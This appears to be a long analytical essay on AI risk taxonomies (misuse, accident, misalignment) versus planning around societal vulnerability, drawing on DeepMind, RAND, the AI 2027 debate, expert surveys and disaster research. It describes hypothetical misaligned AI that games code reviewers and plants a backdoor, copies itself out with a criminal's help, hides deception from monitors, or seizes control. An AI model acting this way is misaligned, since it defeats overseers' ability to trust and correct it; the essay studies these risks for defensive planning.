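| Attackers | Success with the first method | Success with the second method |
|---|---|---|
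| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do better with the second method. If new defences against the first method push them towards the second, each group's success rate will roughly double. A database of AI-assisted attacks that didn't record the attackers' skill could mislead planners in the same way.

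Barry Ezell, who with colleagues had defended the formula, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that lessons from toy examples would apply to real terrorism. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but the examples don't show how often the formula misleads real planners, and it could still be useful if the exceptions were rare. Brown and Cox add that nobody has shown that it does better than chance.

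Brown and Cox reject the use of fixed probabilities for an opponent who reacts, but their criticism gives less support to the three-way division than it might seem. They want officials to calculate which investments would do most for the resilience of infrastructure instead of guessing where attackers will strike. They also want planners to study a whole network instead of scoring its parts, because the loss of an electrical substation matters mainly if it could black out a region. A disaster researcher would agree with much of this.

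### AI systems that look for gaps

Most of this argument concerns human attackers, and it applies to misaligned AI only if the AI also adapts to defences. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues think it can (*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025). Engineers estimate a power network's chance of failure from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and lines. An AI system is harder to divide into parts, and it may find and exploit ways of failing that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system's risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

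They still think assessors can estimate such risks if they use wide bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities. Wide bands help when assessors don't know how a system behaves. They probably wouldn't satisfy Brown and Cox, because even a wide band can become wrong if the system changes its behaviour in response to the safeguards the assessors recommend.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that would adapt in this way. Developers reward a coding AI whenever human reviewers accept its changes. It learns to aim for acceptance instead of good code, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it and give it more permissions, it secretly adds a vulnerability that later lets it install code without review. If the reviewers checked one type of change more carefully, the AI might take shortcuts in another, as the attacker moved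 from site A to site B.

Many systems that Shah and colleagues count as misaligned do not try to get around corrections. Their examples include a model that unfairly rejects loan applications from minority groups and an assistant that agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed. If a bank corrects the bias against one group, the model will not respond by rejecting another group instead, because, unlike the software-writing system, it has no aim that the correction obstructs.

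### Grouping risks by what would reduce them

Google DeepMind's plan groups risks by the measures that work against them. Shah and colleagues found that the groups differ mainly in who, if anyone, is the adversary. The plan does not depend on every misaligned system behaving like an attacker.

| Area | Adversary | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | Keep dangerous abilities from bad actors by vetting users, training models to refuse, monitoring requests and protecting models from theft |
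| Misalignment | The AI system | Supervise training better, then limit the system's permissions and monitor it in case training has failed |
| Mistakes | Nobody | Test the system, release it in stages and check its actions before they take effect |
| Structural risks | No single person or system at fault | Create new norms or institutions, often different ones for each risk |

Some of these measures work against each other. Shah and colleagues write that making AI systems more capable is a major way to reduce mistakes, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. But a more capable system can be more useful to a criminal. Shah and colleagues also list greater capability as one of the conditions for "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system knowingly pursues a long-term goal its developers don't want and takes power away from people to achieve it. A developer who recorded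 only that a system had caused harm wouldn't know whether a more capable version would be safer or more dangerous.

Developers also have to treat a detected error differently depending on its cause. If a system has made a mistake, they can train it on the correct answer. If a monitor has caught a misaligned system deceiving them, training the system to pass the monitor's checks may teach it to hide the deception. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor's results out of training. This is a strong argument for separating misalignment from mistakes, even though both are unintended.

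The separation between misuse and misalignment is less sharp. Both call for monitoring and access limits, which restrict the user in cases of misuse and the AI in cases of misalignment. Some cases also need both sets of measures. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. They would start with the measures for each area and leave open whether the combination needs more.

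Shah and colleagues give another reason for paying more attention to some risks than others. They argue that where developers already defend against adversaries, those defences should also be enough to stop mistakes. This is plausible when an error and an attack would cause harm in the same way. For example, a limit that stops a determined attacker from overloading a power line will also stop a careless operator. But it doesn't follow for every mistake. As they point out, doctors often pass on important information orally, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision. Securing those records against attackers would not give the system the missing information.

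Shah and colleagues think severe harm from a mistake is most plausible in military use, where competition may lead people to deploy AI despite the risks, and in research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without understanding the danger. In both settings, the system could be working for an authorised user who wants no harm to civilians or colleagues, so planners can't rely on defences against intruders to deal with mistakes.

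### Could superintelligence overwhelm any defence?

Backups, shelters and trained staff help only if a society could survive the hazard. Liu and colleagues emphasize vulnerability but make a few exceptions, including the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in and a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable.

They don't put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, on this short list. Yet they describe it as an opponent that would outmanoeuvre every human attempt to persuade, control or coerce it. If that is right, superintelligence probably belongs on the list, and a planner could do little except prevent it from becoming hostile. Prevention would then have to address the particular cause, because aligning a system and keeping it out of a criminal's hands are different tasks.

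A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether AI could kill every human being if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat of this kind, and looked at three possible means:

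- **Nuclear weapons.** Exploding all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would be a catastrophe but would probably leave survivors.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate.** Ordinary global warming would not be enough. A few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

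The team concluded that extinction would be very hard for AI to cause, though not impossible. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep going after society had collapsed. According to Vermeer, none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

This supports a distinction between accidents and deliberate action, at least for human extinction. But several of the measures Vermeer recommends would help whatever the cause. Fewer nuclear weapons, tighter restrictions on the gases and better pandemic surveillance would make extinction less likely whether the danger came from AI, a government or a terrorist.

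Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI system in control of humanity would not need to act quickly, since it might have billions of years to kill everyone. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. On this view, the difficulties the RAND team found matter mainly before people lose control. Isolated survivors of a pandemic wouldn't be safe for long if the AI still ruled everywhere else. A defence would have to prevent the loss of control, so making people harder to kill would not be enough unless it helped them keep power.

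### Armour for the sheep

A dispute in 2025 concerned that earlier stage. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, misaligned AI systems win the trust of their developer and the US government, then wipe out humanity with a biological weapon. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and favours defensive technology, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepted much of the scenario for the sake of argument but questioned whether the attack would succeed.

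Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reproduced Vitalik Buterin's essay and answered it point by point. Buterin's main complaint was that the attackers' technology advances quickly in the scenario while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if the strongest AI could turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He wanted to do more to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") and rely less on hunting down every attacker, because a misaligned AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. He did not promise a clean victory, and he acknowledged that his arguments were stronger if superhuman AI took longer to arrive.

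Kokotajlo agreed that sheep with armour are preferable, but noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't put everyone in body armour. He also agreed that preparation could defeat any particular plan, such as a biological attack, if a rival company had a friendly superintelligence to help. But he didn't expect there to be one, because the leading companies would have merged with their rivals or driven them out. The misaligned systems would then be building the world's defences, and could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. A country with secure networks and power supplies would still have to defeat an army of robots.

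Other readers disagreed about how much time defenders would have. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AI six months behind the leader would lose. Tom Davidson thought six months might be tolerable, because an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. To detect sabotage, Davidson also suggested that a company ask its AI for the 50 best defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI left out a good idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that reasonable people would disagree about the list, so an omission would not persuade enough of them that the AI was hostile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, doubted that people would build defences in time even if they could. He pointed out that nobody had prepared an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before cases appeared.

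The two sides disagree less than the comparison with sheep and wolves suggests, because both think that defending against superintelligence would require other powerful AI systems that people could trust. Whether superintelligence would overwhelm society therefore depends on its intelligence, how far ahead it is, how much protection people have already built, and whether any of the AI systems helping them are aligned. If none are, better hospital backups will make little difference. Making society less vulnerable to superintelligence thus requires alignment research to succeed for some AI systems, even if it fails for the one that attacks.

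The argument about overwhelming hazards also applies only to the most severe cases. A hazard can be too large to survive whether or not anyone intended it, so severity and cause are separate properties. Most misuse, accidents and misaligned behaviour are far less severe, and the existence of an unstoppable superintelligence would be no reason to neglect vulnerability to them.

### Starting from the dangerous state

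Engineers who work on both safety and security have a different answer to the adversary argument. Traditionally, safety specialists tried to prevent unintended losses and security specialists tried to prevent intentional ones. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) proposes a shared method that shifts attention from the threat immediately preceding a loss to the wider structure that let the system become vulnerable to it.

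Suppose a hospital uses AI to set the doses that a pump gives to patients. An analyst using this kind of method would first name the loss to prevent, such as a patient's death from an overdose, and then the dangerous state, in which the pump is ready to deliver more than the patient can tolerate. The analyst would then look for ways the AI's commands could cause that state. The AI might order a dose when it shouldn't, fail to order a stop, act at the wrong time, or continue for too long.

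The analyst waits until then to ask why the system might give such a command. A nurse could have misplaced a decimal point, a hacker could have altered the patient's weight, or the AI could have learned that heavily sedated patients complain less and give the ward better ratings. These are examples of accident, misuse and misalignment, respectively, and a physical limit on the pump would prevent the overdose in all three cases. The hospital could install the limit without knowing which cause was most likely.

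Security specialists who start with attackers tend to protect against the ones they have already imagined. An analyst who starts with the patient may also find a danger that no list of attackers would include. This approach is most useful when many possible causes lead to only a few dangerous states.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, defends a single definition that covers both safety and security. She points out that people can define terms however they like, and so judges a definition by how well it helps them solve the problem. Shah and colleagues judge their headings by much the same standard but reach nearly the opposite result, probably because they and Leveson are designing different things. Google DeepMind builds the model and has to know whether to retrain it or restrict its users, while a hospital that buys the model can put a limit on the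 pump in either case.

Even with this approach, the cause can affect whether a safeguard works. Suppose the pump's software misses one dangerous dose in 100 and a pharmacist who checks the orders also misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, only one dangerous dose in 10,000 gets past both. But a hacker who changes the drug's recorded strength may get a dangerous dose past both, and a misaligned system might do the same by entering a false reason for the high dose. Analysts can find such failures by considering deliberate actions as well as errors, as the joint method does in its last step. They still have to consider intention, but later than they would if they started with misuse, accident and misalignment.

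A planner could also assume the worst about every cause. In the two-site example, dividing the protection between A and B is the right choice against an attacker. But if the event turns out to be random, the expected loss is 19, instead of the 15 from protecting only A. The opposite error is worse, because a planner who expects random events and protects only A will lose 30 to an attacker instead of 20. Dividing the protection is better on average if more than about 29% of events are attacks. So the planner needs to know roughly how common attacks are, but doesn't have to classify each event correctly.

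Assuming the worst can be expensive. A town that treated every storm as an intelligent enemy would spend money guarding places that storms rarely reach. Safety and security can also require opposite things. A locked door keeps out a thief but can trap people in a fire, and planning for a more capable thief doesn't resolve that conflict.

### Will the cause find another way?

The difference between human and AI adversaries still matters despite the argument from system safety, because people can deter some human attackers. Shah and colleagues note that societies prevent deliberate harm partly by making it difficult and partly by making it unattractive, for instance through the threat of prison. Brown and Cox add that a defender can sometimes discourage an attack by showing that it would probably fail. Neither form of deterrence works on hazards such as storms or faulty sensors.

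It is unclear whether anything similar would work on a misaligned AI system. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Davidson suggested that people might offer one such system resources in return for exposing the others. Humans could use courts and contracts to make the offer credible, whereas AI systems plotting to break the law would have less reason to trust each other. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither verify nor enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful. Until somebody settles this, planners shouldn't assume that measures that deter criminals will also deter AI.

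The difference between wanted and unwanted harm is a less reliable guide to whether the cause will adapt. A criminal who fails at one hospital may try the next, while a software fault will not, but people and AI systems can also work around a safeguard without wanting any harm. The paint manufacturer who poisons a river to save money doesn't want dead fish, but if an inspector blocks her drain, she still wants cheap disposal and may use another. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agent that attacked a software project was apparently trying to complete its task.

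For choosing defences, it is therefore more useful to ask whether a safeguard blocks something that a person or AI system is trying to achieve. The criminal, the manufacturer and the agent would then belong together, despite their different labels. An inspector who blocks one of the manufacturer's drains should check the others the following week, in case the manufacturer has switched to one of them. If the waste had come from a cracked pipe, the inspector could repair it without expecting waste to start escaping somewhere else.

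## Does the three-way division distort priorities?

Critics who want to stop sorting AI risks into misuse, accident and misalignment usually assume that people neglect whatever the categories leave out. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make a broad version of this claim. They argue that taxonomies and technical vocabulary make risk look like an objective property of AI models, even though people chose what to name and measure. As a result, they say, technical fixes come before questions of rights, accountability and remedy, and some harms are addressed later.

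For the division to distort priorities in a way that matters, headings must influence what people notice, and what people notice must influence how they spend money and write rules. The neglected measures must also have been able to prevent more harm than the ones people chose. An agency might overlook hospital backups because no heading mentioned them, but it would lose little if the backups would have done little good.

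### A car that won't start

There is good experimental evidence that lists affect what people notice, though it comes from a study about cars. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, which the first group had said caused 39% of failures. The second group should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

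A minister with a list of three kinds of AI risk could make the same mistake. But the participants were estimating frequencies, not spending money, and some may have moved a missing cause to one of the remaining branches. An analyst might similarly file a race between companies under "accident". A health minister also hears from hospitals every week, regardless of what is on the list. A more direct test would give officials the same AI risks under different headings and ask them to divide a budget. Surveys and document counts are weaker evidence because they show what people pay attention to but not why.

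### Which risks 272 experts thought most severe

Judging whether attention has gone to the wrong risks requires some idea of which risks are worst. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

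The experts considered the 24 subdomains of the MIT risk repository. Each rated severity only for subjects they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm on the same scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

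They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity, and the heading each would fall under in the three-way division.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Three-way division |
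|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Any of the three |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Misuse |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | No clear heading |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | No heading, since it is a structural cause |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% | Accident |

The order within the five means little, because their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

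The researchers explain in a note why they separate "dangerous capabilities" from "weapons and cyberattacks". The weapons category covers people who deliberately use AI as a tool. Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, which could cause mass harm "through misuse, misalignment, or accident alike". The experts could therefore rate one of the most severe risks without deciding who or what would cause the harm. The researchers accept that the two categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both.

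A list with only three headings would have had no obvious place for power centralisation or competition, which confirms that the division has gaps. The experts rated both risks highly once they saw them on a list, but the study had no second group working from the three headings alone, so it can't show whether the shorter list would have made experts forget these risks.

Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, but these estimates may be unreliable. Specialists in AI risk may not be good forecasters, and those who agree to take such a survey may be unusually worried. The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than a million deaths.

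The experts expected pragmatic measures to reduce the severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. With these measures, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%. The estimate stayed above 10% for five risks: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half. This may not mean that measures against racing would do the most good, because the researchers described the measures in one sentence and each expert may have imagined a different set. Some may also have assumed that work on the worst risks was already under way.

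### The most vulnerable are not the most responsible

The experts also rated seven kinds of actor on vulnerability and responsibility. They considered AI users and "affected stakeholders", people affected by AI decisions even if they don't use AI, highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They rated developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as most responsible for addressing the risks, and affected stakeholders as only minimally or moderately responsible. One expert said affected stakeholders lack both the agency and the leverage to reduce the risks.

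This gap doesn't show that anyone's priorities are wrong. Passengers are the people most vulnerable to an aircraft failure, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. If developers can prevent a harm more easily than its victims can prepare for it, a taxonomy should draw attention to the developers. But developers may have too little reason to act. A company that slows down to make its product safer bears the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Other dangerous industries address this problem with binding standards and liability, which are rare or absent for AI.

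Responsibility for a risk also doesn't determine where the work to reduce it should happen. A government could reduce the harm by regulating models or by paying for hospital backups. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that problems such as market concentration may need competition policy and labour protections as well as guardrails on models.

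Across most risks, the experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. This is some evidence that different AI risks do harm through the same weak points. However, the researchers' definition of vulnerability combined how much harm a sector would suffer with how exposed it is, which includes how much it depends on AI. Sectors that use a lot of AI may have scored highly mainly because more AI risks can reach them. A sector-wide rating also can't distinguish a bank with excellent backups from one with none.

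### What large companies mention

Much the same team then checked, in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), whether companies talk about the risks that the experts considered severe. They read public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and from 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Of the largest 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The team estimates that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none.

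Only 2% of the largest 100 companies mentioned misalignment, although it has its own heading in the three-way division, which suggests that the division did not guide them. Discrimination was mentioned by 41%, weapons and cyberattacks by 35%, fraud by 29%, loss of privacy by 26% and the devaluation of human creativity by 25%. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 mentioned discrimination and two mentioned misalignment. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed and would probably have raised the figure for misalignment. Still, large companies have given misalignment little attention despite its prominence in AI safety research.

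Companies seem to overlook severe risks. Saeri and colleagues found no clear correlation between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies mentioned it (−0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28). They compared so few risks that a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. None of the 100 largest companies mentioned power centralisation or competitive dynamics.

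Vulnerability was a better predictor of whether a company mentioned a risk. Each extra point on the experts' vulnerability scale went with a 7.4 percentage point rise in the chance of a mention. Even so, companies in extremely vulnerable sectors did not mention the risk in 77% of cases.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks whose harms fall on other people. That would explain the results even if taxonomies had no effect on what companies report. Fraud, for example, costs a bank money, whereas a concentration of power might benefit a very large company.

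A mention doesn't necessarily lead to action, either. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports were judged to discuss it substantively. Seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed actual harm.

### What rules and safety frameworks cover

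Rules for advanced AI mostly name dangerous abilities instead of using the three headings. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, singles out four risks for developers of the most capable models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The *Singapore Consensus* (2026) groups research priorities by the kind of work involved.

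These texts don't follow the three-way division, so it can't have distorted them in any simple way. But they share its emphasis on the hazard. A developer could comply with all of them without learning which hospitals would lose service in an attack.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, one author's attempt in April 2026 to measure such gaps, scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Alignment and control scored highest, at 1.04, followed by governance and institutional risks at 0.85. Human and societal risks (0.35) and economic risks (0.30) scored lowest. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic risks.

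This is weaker evidence of the distortion that critics describe than it first appears, because the 11 risks with almost no coverage include monitoring for deceptive alignment, which belongs under misalignment, as well as safeguards against lost human skills and plans for coordination in a crisis. The author thinks these gaps arise because rules follow what institutions can already do. AI companies know how to test models, whereas a response to mass unemployment would need labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to work together. The scores also come from one person's judgement, and we would not expect a company's policy for testing its own models to cover the labour market.

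The MIT AI Risk Initiative found a different pattern when it used a language model to rate a larger collection of about 1,000 governance documents, most of them proposals from US government bodies. The documents most often covered security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Neither misalignment nor any of the three kinds of malicious use in the initiative's risk repository was among these top five. If the three-way division had shaped these documents, we would expect at least one of them to be there.

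The least covered subjects were AI welfare, interactions between several AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, power centralisation and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that lawmakers may favour subjects that fit existing law or that people have debated for longer. Privacy, for example, had its own laws and regulators before most lawmakers had heard of language models. The ratings are rough because the model tended to overstate the coverage in documents that contained language about governance, which may help explain why governance failure ranked so high. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, which compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

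Another weakness of all such counts is that they look only at documents about AI, so they can miss protections that other rules provide. US health privacy rules already require hospitals to plan for backing up electronic patient data, and the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires many hospitals to plan for backups and recovery. Neither was written for AI risk, but both would help if AI caused an outage.

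### Where the money goes

Budgets would be better evidence than documents, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. In May 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on "systemic AI safety", which included protecting society from deepfakes and cyberattacks. In July 2025 UK AISI and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The alignment fund was nearly twice as large but came later. Two announcements are far too few to show a pattern, and the right ratio might be higher or lower.

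Even complete spending records would be hard to interpret. A charity that funds research on detecting hidden aims in models may call the grant alignment research, but the resulting tools could also expose an engineer who had secretly trained a model to favour himself. Money for hospital backups will usually appear in a health budget, where nobody labels it as AI spending.

It is also hard to tell whether a heading influenced a grant or merely described it. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy decided to give less priority to the effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs. If Karnofsky based that decision on grounds such as how gradually those harms would develop, Open Philanthropy would probably have made the same choice with different headings. But the headings might have shaped those reasons by grouping lost jobs with other effects that seemed equally gradual, and we can't tell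 from the post whether they did.

### Would the neglected measures prevent more harm?

The claim that the three-way division does damage depends most on how valuable the neglected measures are, and the evidence is weakest on that point. The obvious source to check is MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, which describes a collection of 2,206 measures from 47 frameworks published between 2018 and 2026. Researchers screened more than 12,000 records to find the frameworks and also asked 104 experts for suggestions. They classified each measure by its purpose, how it works, who carries it out and when, which risk it addresses, and which stage of risk management it supports. The measures range from changing how developers build AI to helping society adapt.

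Counting how many of the 2,206 measures act on society and how many act on models or their developers would be little help in judging priorities. The collection excludes documents about a single sector, risk or type of AI system, such as a manual on how hospitals should keep working during an outage. Measures against vulnerability tend to be specific to a place or an industry, so this rule probably leaves out more of them than of measures for AI developers. A count would also give a vague recommendation the same weight as a detailed programme. The collection covers what people have proposed, not which measures organisations use or how well they work.

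Lists drawn from frameworks can miss measures that people take in practice. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extended an earlier version of the MIT list, which had 831 measures from 13 frameworks, with categories based on what people had done after real AI incidents. The expanded list is a better guide to practice, but it favours responses to harms that have already happened. If a backup prevented an outage, for example, there would probably be no incident to study.

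The Delphi study doesn't fill this gap either, since it reports that it did not ask which measures would work or how much they would cost. A severe risk can be hard to reduce, so a ranking of risks doesn't show which measures to take first. In the example of the 1,000 hospitals, the minister had to compare both the prices and the effects of the measures. Without such a comparison for real measures, nobody can say whether shifting money from models to society would increase or reduce deaths.

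### Terrorism, hurricanes and the headings of 2001

US emergency planning after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a historical parallel, because officials gave terrorism priority over other causes of disaster. In 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, whose founding law made preventing terrorism central to its mission.

In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how this had affected firefighters, police and other first responders. Twelve of the department's 15 planning scenarios were terrorist attacks. Nearly three-quarters of the department's grant money for first responders that year went to three programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Yet more than 80% of the capabilities on the department's own list were useful both in terrorist attacks and in natural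 or accidental disasters.

A month later Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people along the Gulf Coast. Many critics blamed the emphasis on terrorism for the slow and disorganised response, but the official inquiries reached more complicated conclusions. A House of Representatives committee found that the crisis was "not only predictable, it was predicted". FEMA had simulated a hurricane flooding the city in a July 2004 exercise called Hurricane Pam, but a lack of money delayed the follow-up work. A Senate committee blamed officials who had ignored long-standing warnings, made poor decisions just before and after the storm, relied on systems that failed and provided weak leadership. FEMA also had many unfilled posts.

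Neither committee treated the priority on terrorism as the main cause. It may well have contributed, by taking money and senior officials' time away from planning for storms. But officials had not forgotten about hurricanes, as the exercise shows. Some of the city's flood walls collapsed because of design errors that engineers had made before 2001. Equipment bought with terrorism grants could also be useful in a flood. Estimating how many people died because of the priority would require knowing what FEMA would have done with different instructions, which the inquiries couldn't observe.

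The parallel shows that a priority based on cause can determine where a lot of money goes. But the heading here had the force of law, and it followed an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people. Fear of another attack would probably have moved money towards counterterrorism even if Congress had given the department a more neutral mission. Headings in an AI risk taxonomy usually have much less power, though they would have more if a legislature wrote them into an agency's duties or a grant's conditions.

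### How to find out

The evidence that the three-way division causes neglect is so far indirect. Profit, existing law and the skills of the institutions involved could explain much of the pattern of neglect.

Comparing organisations that use different taxonomies wouldn't show whether the taxonomies affect priorities, because organisations choose their own. A ministry that already cares about hospitals will tend to adopt a list that mentions them, and its later spending on hospitals will look like an effect of the list. A better test would use a change that the organisations didn't choose. For example, a government could order half of its regional health agencies, picked at random, to add vulnerability to their lists of AI risks. Researchers could then compare what the two halves bought over the next few years, and later how many of their hospitals kept working when systems failed.

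## Planning around vulnerability: what would change

A health agency that added vulnerability to its list of AI risks would have to choose between a separate plan for each way AI might fail or be abused and a single plan for hospitals that lose their records for any reason. Disaster researchers have already studied the same choice for floods, explosions and chemical leaks.

### One plan for many hazards

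*Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994) draws on about forty years of research, much of it from the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center. One criterion is that planning should be generic instead of specific to one "agent", the thing that does the damage. In many countries, separate organisations were planning for floods, nuclear accidents and chemical spills, but Quarantelli argued that many of the human and organisational problems are the same in each. People believe or ignore an evacuation warning for the same reasons whether it concerns a cyclone or radioactive fallout. After a disaster, ordinary survivors do most of the early search and rescue, and medical staff tend to treat the less seriously injured first. A single plan can address these problems at lower cost and with fewer gaps.

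Quarantelli thought the important differences between disasters were in features such as how much warning people get, how quickly the event begins and how far it spreads. Earthquakes and explosions are physically different, but both usually strike without warning. The same reasoning would group a criminal attack with a botched software update if each suddenly shuts down a hospital's records. An AI system that slowly fills the records with errors would belong in a separate group, because staff might not notice the errors for weeks.

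Generic planning has limits, some of which Quarantelli acknowledged. A general plan needs special provisions for some hazards, such as how to decontaminate an area after a radiation leak. Firefighters usually hurry to a fire, but they should hold back if unidentified chemicals are involved, because a hasty response can turn a minor accident into a major one. They therefore need to know something about the hazard before they act. Quarantelli also excluded catastrophes, which he thought differ from disasters at least as much as disasters differ from everyday emergencies. The research covered natural and technological disasters, in which nobody studies the plan and attacks its weakest point.

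In York University's *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards*, disaster researcher Ali Asgary asks governments to consider AI in every phase of ordinary emergency management, from prevention to recovery. He still sorts AI hazards into intentional ones, unintentional ones and AI taking over human control, which is close to the division into misuse, accident and misalignment. He evidently sees no conflict between using those categories and preparing society.

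### Acting after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) traces harm through five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests acts on the first step, and restricting who can use it acts on the second.

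Bernardi and colleagues expect such measures to become less effective as training gets cheaper. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can also remove some safeguards, and thieves can steal models. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more "adaptation", which means reducing the harm from a capability that already exists and has already spread. They divide it into three kinds, and illustrate them with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff:

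- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can threaten to punish the criminal.
- **Defence** stops the use from causing the initial harm. Staff can learn to recognise fraudulent emails, and the company can require a colleague's approval before anyone opens a sensitive file.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after the initial harm. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them.

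In disaster research terms, avoidance acts mainly on the hazard, defence mostly on vulnerability, and remedy on the capacity to recover, so adaptation covers more than reducing vulnerability. Unlike restrictions on models, it also doesn't block legitimate uses. A model that refuses every question about viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it will also hinder students and vaccine researchers. Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as aids to brainstorming and don't claim that any particular one is worth its cost.

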